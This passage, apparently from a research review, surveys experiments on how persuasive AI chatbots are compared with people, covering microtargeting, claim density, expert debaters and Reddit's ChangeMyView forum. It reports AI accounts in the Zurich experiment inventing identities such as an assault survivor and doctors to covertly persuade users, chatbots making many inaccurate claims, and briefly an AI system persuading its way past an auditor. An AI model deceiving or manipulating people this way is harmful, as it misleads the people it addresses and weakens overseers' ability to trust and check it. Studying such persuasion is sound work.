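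One likely reason for the lack of further gain is that the characteristics overlap. Someone who knows a voter's party already knows much about their ideology and moral values. Another is that each added characteristic splits the data into smaller groups.

Suppose 11,500 people each see one of ten ads about a policy, and are grouped by characteristics that each have two values. With one characteristic, there are 20 combinations of ad and group, with 575 people in each. With four characteristics, there are 160 combinations, with about 72 people in each. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each average rises from about 1 point to 3, which could hide most differences between ads. A good statistical model can reduce this problem by combining information across groups, but can't eliminate it.

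David Rand, one of the researchers, also told MIT News that political campaigns rarely get reliable information about how people voted or what they now think. This makes it harder for them to keep improving their targeting than it is for a platform advertising a product, which can often see who bought it.

Tappin's team tested political and demographic characteristics and values, so their result is only indirect evidence about the Big Five, but it makes psychographic targeting look unpromising. A campaign can often look up a voter's party or guess it fairly well. A personality score is less certain and, to be useful, would have to add something that party does not.

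### What a language model changes

Human-run psychographic targeting made poor predictions about individuals. In the Facebook experiments, matching ads to personality had little or no advantage over the best single ad, and political campaigns had little feedback to learn from. Writing the messages was also expensive. A campaign that sorts people into low, medium and high on each of the Big Five traits has 243 possible profiles to write for, and would need 243 new messages for the next issue.

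Language models remove most of the cost of writing additional versions of a message. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that ChatGPT could write personalized messages that influenced people more than non-personalized ones. But additional versions help only if they work better. Tappin's team already had a range of ads and gained nothing from choosing among them more finely.

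The team could choose only from existing ads, so Tappin's result can't rule out that microtargeting would work better with new ones. There may have been no ad that suited, say, an older Republican who cares most about fairness, and a language model could have written one. But the new ad would have to work better on that voter than the best ad for Republicans in general, and the campaign would have little data for judging whether it did.

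Conversation may be a more important change. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* identifies the lack of dialogue as a basic limit of older microtargeting, along with the work of profiling people and writing for them. A chatbot can ask people questions instead of relying on a guess about them, as an ad must. The commuter who opposes the railway might mention her brother's farm in her first message, which neither her likes nor her personality scores would have revealed. That is her actual objection, so the chatbot no longer has to infer her openness and rely on it to predict which argument will work.

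A chatbot also gets some of the feedback that campaigns lacked, because it can read a voter's reply and try another argument. But like a campaign run by people, it won't find out how she votes.

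## How persuasive chatbots are and what makes them so

In the largest experiments so far, the most persuasive chatbots were those that made the most factual claims. If chatbots persuaded people mainly by answering their objections, we would instead expect the most persuasive ones to be those that respond best to the individual.

### Messages and conversations

Early language models wrote about as persuasively as ordinary people. Stanford Department of Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* summarizes experiments in which reading a message from one of these models typically moved people's support for a policy by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

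Conversations with later models had larger effects. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message written by a model and others chat with the model. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved them by 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5 points.

The extra three points could come from the models' ability to respond to what people typed, from the amount of text participants read, or both. The conversations averaged seven turns, so participants probably read far more than 200 words, and the researchers didn't test one message as long as a whole conversation.

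Chatbots can also influence voters. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this in several votes, including the 2024 American presidential election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*, the effects were larger on a ballot measure that divided people less along party lines. A chatbot arguing for the measure raised support among skeptics by nearly 15 points. The larger effect fits the earlier evidence that people's choice of candidate in a general election is especially hard to change.

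### Larger models and different instructions

The 2025 experiments also tested whether larger models persuade better. The researchers measured scale by the computation used to train a model. Each tenfold increase went with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. When they gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, so that little else differed, the gain was 1.83 points.

Scale predicted persuasiveness poorly among models that their developers had trained for conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6 points, though it is probably the same size as the March version. OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o therefore seems to have added 3.2 points, about as much as Hackenburg and colleagues would expect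 from a hundredfold increase in scale.

A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Besides telling models simply to be persuasive or to supply facts, the researchers tried six instructions based on theories of persuasion. One was to use moral reframing, presenting a policy in terms of the listener's values, such as describing a new railway line to a patriotic voter as a national achievement. Another was to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

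Both of these methods depend on understanding the listener, and both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Supplying facts did best, beating that instruction by 2.29 points, and the next-best method beat it by 1.37.

This doesn't show that psychological methods are ineffective in general. A model that understands the listener poorly might appeal to the wrong value or ask clumsy questions, and people may respond less to empathy from a machine. As with the small gain from personalization, the result could mean that understanding people matters little for persuasion or that these models understood people poorly.

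### More claims and more errors

To see why some conversations were more persuasive than others, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each one. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

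Many of the additional claims were wrong. A language model with web search rated 81% of all the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But telling the most persuasive models to supply facts made them less accurate.

| Accurate claims (%) | Told to supply facts | Given other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 56 | 70 |
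| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 72 | 82 |

The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiments as a whole give better evidence: conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps the errors arise because a model that tries to produce 25 facts on a narrow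 subject runs out of true ones.

However, false claims seem to work about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders found that participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Facts can change even beliefs that seem to resist evidence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, on subjects from the moon landings to vaccines. In 2026, Costello and others reported that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Models that can do both have a more general ability to build a convincing case, not just the advantage of arguing for the truth.

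### Early comparisons with human persuaders

Until 2025, there was little evidence that language models were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The uncertainty interval ran from about 1.2 points in people's favor to 2.3 in the models' favor.

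That average is weak evidence of how persuasive current chatbots are. The researchers stopped looking for studies in May 2025, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the comparisons used single messages instead of conversations. The results also varied considerably between studies.

One of the seven was an early version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which did find AI more persuasive. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. As they decided on each answer, a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

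| Quiz takers who chose the answer their partner argued for (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Partner argued for the right answer | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 45.7 | 35.4 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This fell to 62.4% when other people argued for wrong answers, and to 55.1% when Claude did. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also misled quiz takers more often than people had, but it was no better than people at steering them toward right answers. These comparisons are less reliable because the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

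Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no such drop. An auditor who works with the same AI system every day may therefore be harder to mislead than someone who uses it once, as long as the auditor can catch some of its false claims.

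### Debaters and canvassers

The quiz takers' human partners had a reason to try hard, but they weren't skilled persuaders. The expert study was a harder test. Its participants typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes about one of ten British policy issues, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

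| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues let them choose the issues, paid them for an average of eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. No ordinary person, tournament winner or debater scored higher than AI when the researchers estimated each person's effect separately.

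AI also persuaded more of the people who initially opposed the policy. After a conversation with AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after a conversation with a person.

The format may have put some of the human experts at a disadvantage. Canvassers used to speaking with people couldn't use their voice or face. Human persuaders also couldn't paste prepared text or start typing before their partner replied. The study therefore shows that AI is better at typed persuasion between strangers, but people might do better in person or with somebody who already trusts them.

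### AI at human speed

AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences explained AI's lead.

The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written instead. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

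When the researchers then limited the AI to about the same message length and typing speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

If AI had been winning because it understood people better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead under the length limit, because it could still have chosen the right argument and made it more briefly. The limit also reduced the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

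But besides affecting the number of facts, the limit made participants feel less understood, by 6.8 points, perhaps because short replies left less room to address what they had said. The slowed AI also matched some of the best debaters in the world, who presumably understand their audiences quite well. This suggests that the AI had no more useful insight into people than the debaters had, but it doesn't show that the AI had none.

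### What the number of claims explains

In the expert study, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was small enough to be due to chance.

The debaters' results don't fit this pattern perfectly. An increase of 54% corresponded to about 1.6 extra claims, so the coached debaters must have made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Diminishing returns can't easily explain this, because going from 12 claims to 37 still made AI about four points more persuasive. Each claim seems to have persuaded people more when it came from a debater. The debaters may have chosen claims that suited the other person,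 or people may give more weight to a partner who seems human.

Liu and colleagues propose instead that AI is more persuasive because it sounds more certain. In their quiz, Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than people did, and this accounted for part of its lead. But in the expert study, AI used fewer such words than people, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where a partner who sounds sure might really know the answer, than in an argument about policy. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz, compared with 14 for people, which may have helped too.

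Even if the number of claims is what matters, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade everyone a little, and the effects add up. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Or different arguments may persuade different people, so a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one that persuades a given person.

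The last possibility would change what we can infer from the results about insight. Suppose there are 20 arguments for a railway line, and each resident would be persuaded by exactly one of them, but which one varies between residents. A persuader who picks four at random will persuade 20% of residents on average, and one who picks 12 will persuade 60%. A chatbot that makes all 20 will persuade everybody without knowing anything about them. A persuader who understood a particular resident could persuade that resident with one argument.

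On this account, individual differences matter a great deal, but the chatbot makes up for not knowing them by producing many arguments quickly. This would also explain why adding information about the target helped so little in the 2025 experiments, since knowing which argument counts doesn't help a chatbot that already makes all of them. Insight into the target would then matter most when the target won't read much, as with a busy engineer who stops after two sentences and never reaches the twentieth argument.

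If the effects of claims simply add up, or if a long list impresses people, then knowing the listener would help little even in a short message. Researchers could test this by limiting a chatbot to one or two claims and comparing claims chosen for the listener with claims chosen at random.

In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, which is some evidence against the idea that people are persuaded mainly by someone who understands them. The evidence is weaker than an experiment that assigned approaches would provide, because the persuaders chose their own.

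### Changing opinions and changing actions

Persuaders often want people to act, and facts seem to matter less for getting them to do so. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for an average of seven minutes with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They could then go to a separate website and sign the petition with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

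The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few data points, and the true correlation could still be positive and fairly strong.

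In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the techniques as it went along added 23.7. If models were very good at working out what would persuade a particular person, the freedom to choose should have helped more.

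The difference may be partly because the two effects came from different people. Conversations changed opinions mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who already agrees with a petition doesn't need more reasons to support it, but may need a push to sign it. A persuader therefore benefits from knowing whether the target already agrees, though it can find that out by asking one question.

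The expert study included a test with real money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise donations for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised over £800,000 for the charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. This also supplies information, but about the result of acting rather than the merits of a policy. The experiment didn't test whether the number of such facts mattered. A pound is also a small sum, whereas a technician who resets a password for a stranger could lose his job.

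### What remains months later

Most of the effect of a conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. For the expert study, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation.

| Effect on opinions (points) | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
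|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The remaining effect of AI was small but unlikely to be due to chance, while the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, participants received another £1 to keep or give away, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

These results make it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because politeness would probably not last for months. Still, a single conversation long before an election would have little effect on its outcome. But a fraudster, or an AI system trying to get past an auditor, may need the persuasion to last only a few minutes.

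Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or build up. Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, so they could hear its arguments many times, but they would also have more chances to notice when it is wrong, as the quiz takers did.

### People who are paid to listen

All of these experiments with chatbots relied on volunteers, and the participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the same chatbot would perform on a campaign's website. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 12.9 points, but only one in a hundred people who see the chatbot talks with it for 14 minutes. The average effect on everyone who sees it is then about 0.13 points, even if those who talk respond as strongly as the volunteers did.

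The problem is less serious than it could be. Participants in the 2025 experiments had to complete only two turns to get paid but averaged seven, which means many chose to continue. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made little difference. In the expert study, AI had a clear lead over people in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined. But weighting can't show how people who would never sign up for such a study would respond.

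Participants in these experiments are also paid, which gives them a reason to reply and keep reading. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get the target to reply and keep them interested long enough to read dozens of claims. That may require some understanding of what the target cares about, even if the argument itself does not.

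## Evidence from an online debate forum

r/ChangeMyView is a debate forum on Reddit whose users are unpaid. They post an opinion with their reasons for it, and other users try to talk them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a "delta" (the Greek letter Δ) and explains what changed. The forum is therefore a public record of which arguments persuaded which people.

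In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues turned this record into a dataset of 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, with about 1.26 million posts and replies. Researchers still use the dataset. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, tests whether telling stories makes comments more persuasive.

### What a delta measures

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) point out in *Change My View?* that changes of view range from abandoning an opinion to qualifying it or conceding a good point. A poster who opposes a new railway line might award a delta for learning that construction will take four years instead of six, and still oppose the line. Each delta counts the same, so success rates on the forum can't be converted into points on an agreement scale. Posters may also change their minds slightly without awarding a delta, and a delta doesn't show whether the change lasts.

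The forum's users are unusually open to persuasion, because the rules ask them to accept that they may be wrong or to want help changing their view. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of posters awarded no delta in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers. A single comment succeeds far less often than a whole discussion. *ARGUS* reports that 2.3% of comments in its hand-labeled sample earned a delta.

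Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, one successful and one not. Longer replies did better, and length alone identified the successful reply about 60% of the time. A formula that compared each reply's wording with the post's was right 65% of the time. Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post, perhaps because they raised points the poster hadn't considered.

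Posts that attracted more challengers were more likely to end in a delta. But in exchanges that mostly pursued one argument, several challengers did worse than a single challenger, even with the same number of replies. Variety of arguments may therefore matter more than the number of challengers, as we would expect if different arguments persuade different people. Alternatively, weak arguments may attract more challengers.

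Freeborn and colleagues found that replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a delta, while those that used logic and evidence were slightly less likely to. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which chatbots persuaded best by supplying facts, but those experiments are better evidence of what causes people to change their minds because researchers assigned the approach at random. Forum commenters choose their own approach, and they may concede more when a poster is already softening.

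### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI persuaders on the forum. They report the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
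- In the community condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the first two conditions. The system produced 16 drafts for each post, and a language model picked a winner by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies before they appeared.

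The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal attributes | 18.0 | 13 to 25 |
| AI with only the post | 16.8 | 12 to 23 |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0 | 5 to 14 |
| People | 2.7 | 2 to 3 |

The 1.2-point gap between the personalized and generic conditions is far too small to show that personal attributes helped. If each condition had a third of the 478 posts, the gap would be about two deltas, and its 95% interval would run from about −7 to +10 points. Reliably detecting a true gain of 1.2 points would take more than 15,000 posts per condition.

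The result is also compatible with a substantial gain, since an extra 10 points would raise the generic success rate by more than half. Even in the generic condition, the models had each poster's own reasons, because posters have to explain their opinions in at least 500 characters. The experiment therefore tested whether five demographic guesses, some of them probably wrong, help a persuader who already knows why the target holds an opinion.

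### Why the lead over people is uncertain

The AI's lead over people is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. People chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, so their 2.7% success rate includes brief and late comments. The AI usually replied after about 15 minutes, and in the older data the first two challengers were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The Zurich team reports that its results hold after adjusting for timing, but this can't correct for differences in effort.

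Comparing the AI with committed users addresses part of this problem. The personalized AI had a higher success rate than about 99% of people who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and a higher rate than 98% of a smaller group who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

Excluding deleted posts could also have inflated the AI's success rate, if people deleted posts more often when the AI's reply had failed. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* (2025), the accounts earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments in total, or 7.7%, which is still nearly three times the human rate.

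Choosing the best of 16 drafts may have contributed a good deal to the AI's success. People can revise their comments too, but few would write 16 versions. Suppose the judge picks the better of two drafts 65% of the time, about as often as Tan's formula picked the successful reply. The best draft has to win four rounds, so it wins the tournament 18% of the time (0.65⁴), compared with 6% if the system picked a draft at random. The researchers never posted drafts that hadn't gone through this selection, so nobody knows how much of the AI's success came from writing well and how much from selection.

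The AI also lied about itself. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother, and others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. An invented experience can make an argument more credible or harder to challenge, and honest commenters can't use one. The AI's lead may therefore come partly from lying. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalized condition. If they were more common there, the comparison between the two AI conditions would also fail to separate the effect of knowing the target from the effect of a false identity.

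The forum bans undisclosed bots, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. In their instructions, they falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation and filed a complaint. The university's ethics committee, which had approved the study, formally warned the project's leader but judged the harm minor and did not oppose publication. The team decided not to publish, so the extended abstract is the main account of the results.

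### OpenAI's test with outside raters

OpenAI also used r/ChangeMyView to test persuasion, but without posting on it. According to the *o3 mini system card* (2025), OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write their own replies. Human raters scored the persuasiveness of each reply from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in total. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one.

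GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between 80% and 90%. OpenAI concluded that the models argued well but were not clearly superhuman, a level it set at well above 95%. It was still using the test in early 2025, shortly before it stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework.

This method avoids deceiving anyone, but the raters aren't the people the replies are meant to persuade. A rater who never opposed the railway can judge whether a reply is clear and polite, but may not know whether it answers the objection that matters to the poster.

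Another study suggests that raters and posters can disagree widely. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 reply to old posts, then asked crowdworkers to compare the replies with human comments that had earned deltas. In 83% of cases, the crowdworkers thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The models were old and two were small, so it would be surprising if they outdid comments that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly all their replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the study's title, and raters may have rewarded the pleasant tone. A high score from outside raters is therefore weak evidence that a model can persuade the poster.

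### Predicting which comment will work

A persuader who could predict which comment would earn a delta from a particular poster would have a useful model of that person. Language models do this poorly when given only the discussion. Freeborn and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 unfinished discussions and asked how likely a delta was. Its estimates, even after the researchers adjusted them, were slightly less accurate than a forecast based on how often deltas occur.

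Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tested whether a poster's earlier writing helps predict if a given reply will earn a delta. Their system first identifies what would be useful to know about the poster. For a post about healthcare, this might be whether the person puts individual freedom above collective benefit. The system then searches the person's history for relevant comments and summarizes them in a short profile, which a language model uses to make the prediction. The researchers trained the system to favor profiles that led to correct predictions.

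The table shows results for 168 posts not used in training. The F1 score again combines the share of successful comments that a model finds with the share of its predictions of success that are correct. The last two columns show how often the model scores a successful comment higher than an unsuccessful one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | F1 without history | F1 with history | Pairs ranked correctly without history (%) | Pairs ranked correctly with history (%) |
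|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 65.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 64.2 | 63.0 |

The F1 score for Llama-3.3-70B rose by 42%, but its ranking of comments improved by only three points. F1 can rise just because a model predicts success more often. Suppose 10 of 100 comments earned deltas. A model that predicts success for its top four and is right about two has an F1 of 0.29. If it keeps the same ranking but predicts success for its top 20, and is right about seven, its F1 is 0.47. A persuader choosing between messages needs a better ranking, and the history improved the ranking only slightly for two models and not at all for the third.

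Profiles that contained only demographic attributes did worse than the trained profiles with all three models. With GPT-4o mini, they reduced the F1 score to 0.08, well below its score with no profile. This fits the Zurich result, where demographic attributes added little or nothing. More text didn't help by itself either. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 0.37 when given a poster's latest 10 comments directly, and 0.26 when given the latest 500.

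The most useful parts of a person's history also differed among the three models. For any two models, the five most useful comments overlapped by only about a quarter, and the rankings of all the comments were almost unrelated. If the comments revealed something stable about what persuades a person, we would expect the rankings to be more similar. The profiles may partly have compensated for each model's own weaknesses, though the measure of usefulness was probably noisy too.

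In *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025), a model had to identify which of several replies to a post had earned a delta, a task closer to the choice a persuader faces. The test had 133 cases from 41 people. The model used these people's conversations from 2013 to 2022 to predict deltas they awarded in 2023 and 2024.

Without personal history, six small and medium-sized models put the successful reply in their top three 37% to 42% of the time. Showing them three of the person's recent conversations changed this rate by less than two percentage points in either direction. The full method, which trained a separate add-on for each person and taught the model to reason about that person, raised it by 4 to 11 points. Qwen2.5-14B improved the most, from 41.3% to 52.0%, or about 14 more correct choices out of 133.

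Some of that gain came from reasoning about the task and not from knowing the person. Zhang and colleagues tested this by swapping in other users' profiles. The models' performance fell, so the right history did matter, but with a very different user's profile it was still better than without personalization. Performance was worst with the profiles of similar users. The researchers suggest that different replies can persuade people with similar posting histories, and that the model then confidently applies the wrong preferences.

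These tests used older models, so newer ones may learn more from the same records. But the records were unusually informative because each of the 41 people had already awarded at least ten deltas, so the models could train on examples of what had changed that person's mind. Someone who has never posted on such a forum has left no record of this kind, though a chatbot they talk to every day could gradually collect one.

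## What knowing the individual adds to persuasion

In the forum experiment, using guesses about a poster's age, politics and other attributes did not detectably increase persuasion. Laboratory experiments can test personalization more cleanly because researchers can randomly assign people a tailored message or a generic one. Their results conflict, largely because they compared and measured different things. Estimating the most that personalization could add helps us judge whether a gain is large or small.

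### How much a persuader could gain

Suppose a campaign has eight messages in favor of a railway line. Each raises support by 5 points on average, but the message about journey times might move one resident by 8 points and another by 2. If the standard deviation of these individual effects, s, is 2 points and the effects follow a bell curve, a given message moves about two thirds of residents by between 3 and 7 points.

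The campaign asks a language model to predict how far each resident's response to each message will be above or below the average. Call the correlation between these predictions and the real differences r. When a prediction is one standard deviation above average, the real response is then r × s points above average, on average. The campaign sends each resident the message with the highest prediction. If E(k) is the average of the highest of k random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then:

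gain from personalization ≈ r × s × E(k)

E(k) is 0.56 for two messages, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred. With eight messages, an s of 2 points and an r of 0.2, the gain is 0.2 × 2 × 1.42, or about 0.6 points. With perfect predictions, the gain would be about 2.8 points. These values are only illustrative, though 0.2 is close to the correlation between digital twins' answers and real people's answers in the test on 19 new studies. Predicting how a message will change someone's opinion may well be harder than predicting their answers.

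Language models make it easy to write more messages, but going from eight messages to a hundred would raise the gain only from 0.6 points to 1.0. Doubling r would raise it to 1.1 with the original eight. Weak predictions also help little in choosing a message for one particular person. With an r of 0.2, the campaign picks the best of the eight messages for a given resident only about one time in five, compared with one in eight if it chose at random.

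The formula assumes that all the messages work equally well on average. If one is clearly better, the campaign can send it to everybody, and personalization adds less. The formula also assumes that a resident's responses to different messages are independent. An easily persuaded person may respond strongly to all eight, but that doesn't help the campaign choose between them, so s should include only the differences that remain after accounting for how persuadable each resident is overall.

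The formula assumes that differences follow a bell curve, which could make its estimates far too low. In the earlier example, only one of 20 arguments for the line works on any given resident. If that argument moves the resident by 20 points, an argument picked at random gains 1 point on average, and knowing the right one adds another 19. The formula would put the value of perfect knowledge at only about 8 points. The commuter who opposes the railway because of her brother's farm may be someone whom only one argument would move.

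### What a small gain means

The table shows the gain in points for different values of r and s, again with eight messages.

| Differences between people (s) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 points | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The same gain of 0.6 points could come from poor predictions about people who differ a fair amount, or from perfect predictions about people who respond almost alike. A better model of each person could add more than two points in the first case but nothing in the second.

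A system with a good model of people may still predict badly if it knows only someone's age and party, because these facts reveal little about which argument will work. Researchers also can't measure s directly, because they can't see how the same person would have responded to a different message. So when an experiment finds only a small gain from personalization, the cause could be the system, its information or the people, and the experiment doesn't show which.

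### Ads matched to personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote messages for people with particular traits. The prompts were simple, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." In most of the studies, participants judged messages written for different kinds of people. Outgoing people and open people tended to prefer the ads written for their own trait, but matching ads to agreeableness never had a clear effect. Of 33 effects the researchers tested, 20 were statistically significant.

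This shows that the models could write ads that suit different personalities. Like the Facebook experiments, it doesn't show how much an advertiser would gain over sending everyone the same ad.

The last study did compare personalized ads with generic ones. GPT-3.5 wrote ads for each of 297 people based on their most unusual trait, identified by an earlier questionnaire. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw a personalized ad first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic ad first, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and both could be due to chance. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip has more to tailor, since an ad can offer nightlife to one person and a free schedule to another.

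The personalized Rome ads may also have been better ads for everybody. The three published examples are all longer than the generic ad, and the study didn't test this possibility by showing people ads written for someone else. The study also took people's traits from a questionnaire. GPT-4's guesses from status updates had a correlation of only 0.31 with questionnaire scores. If the gain shrank in proportion, it would fall from $117 to about $36.

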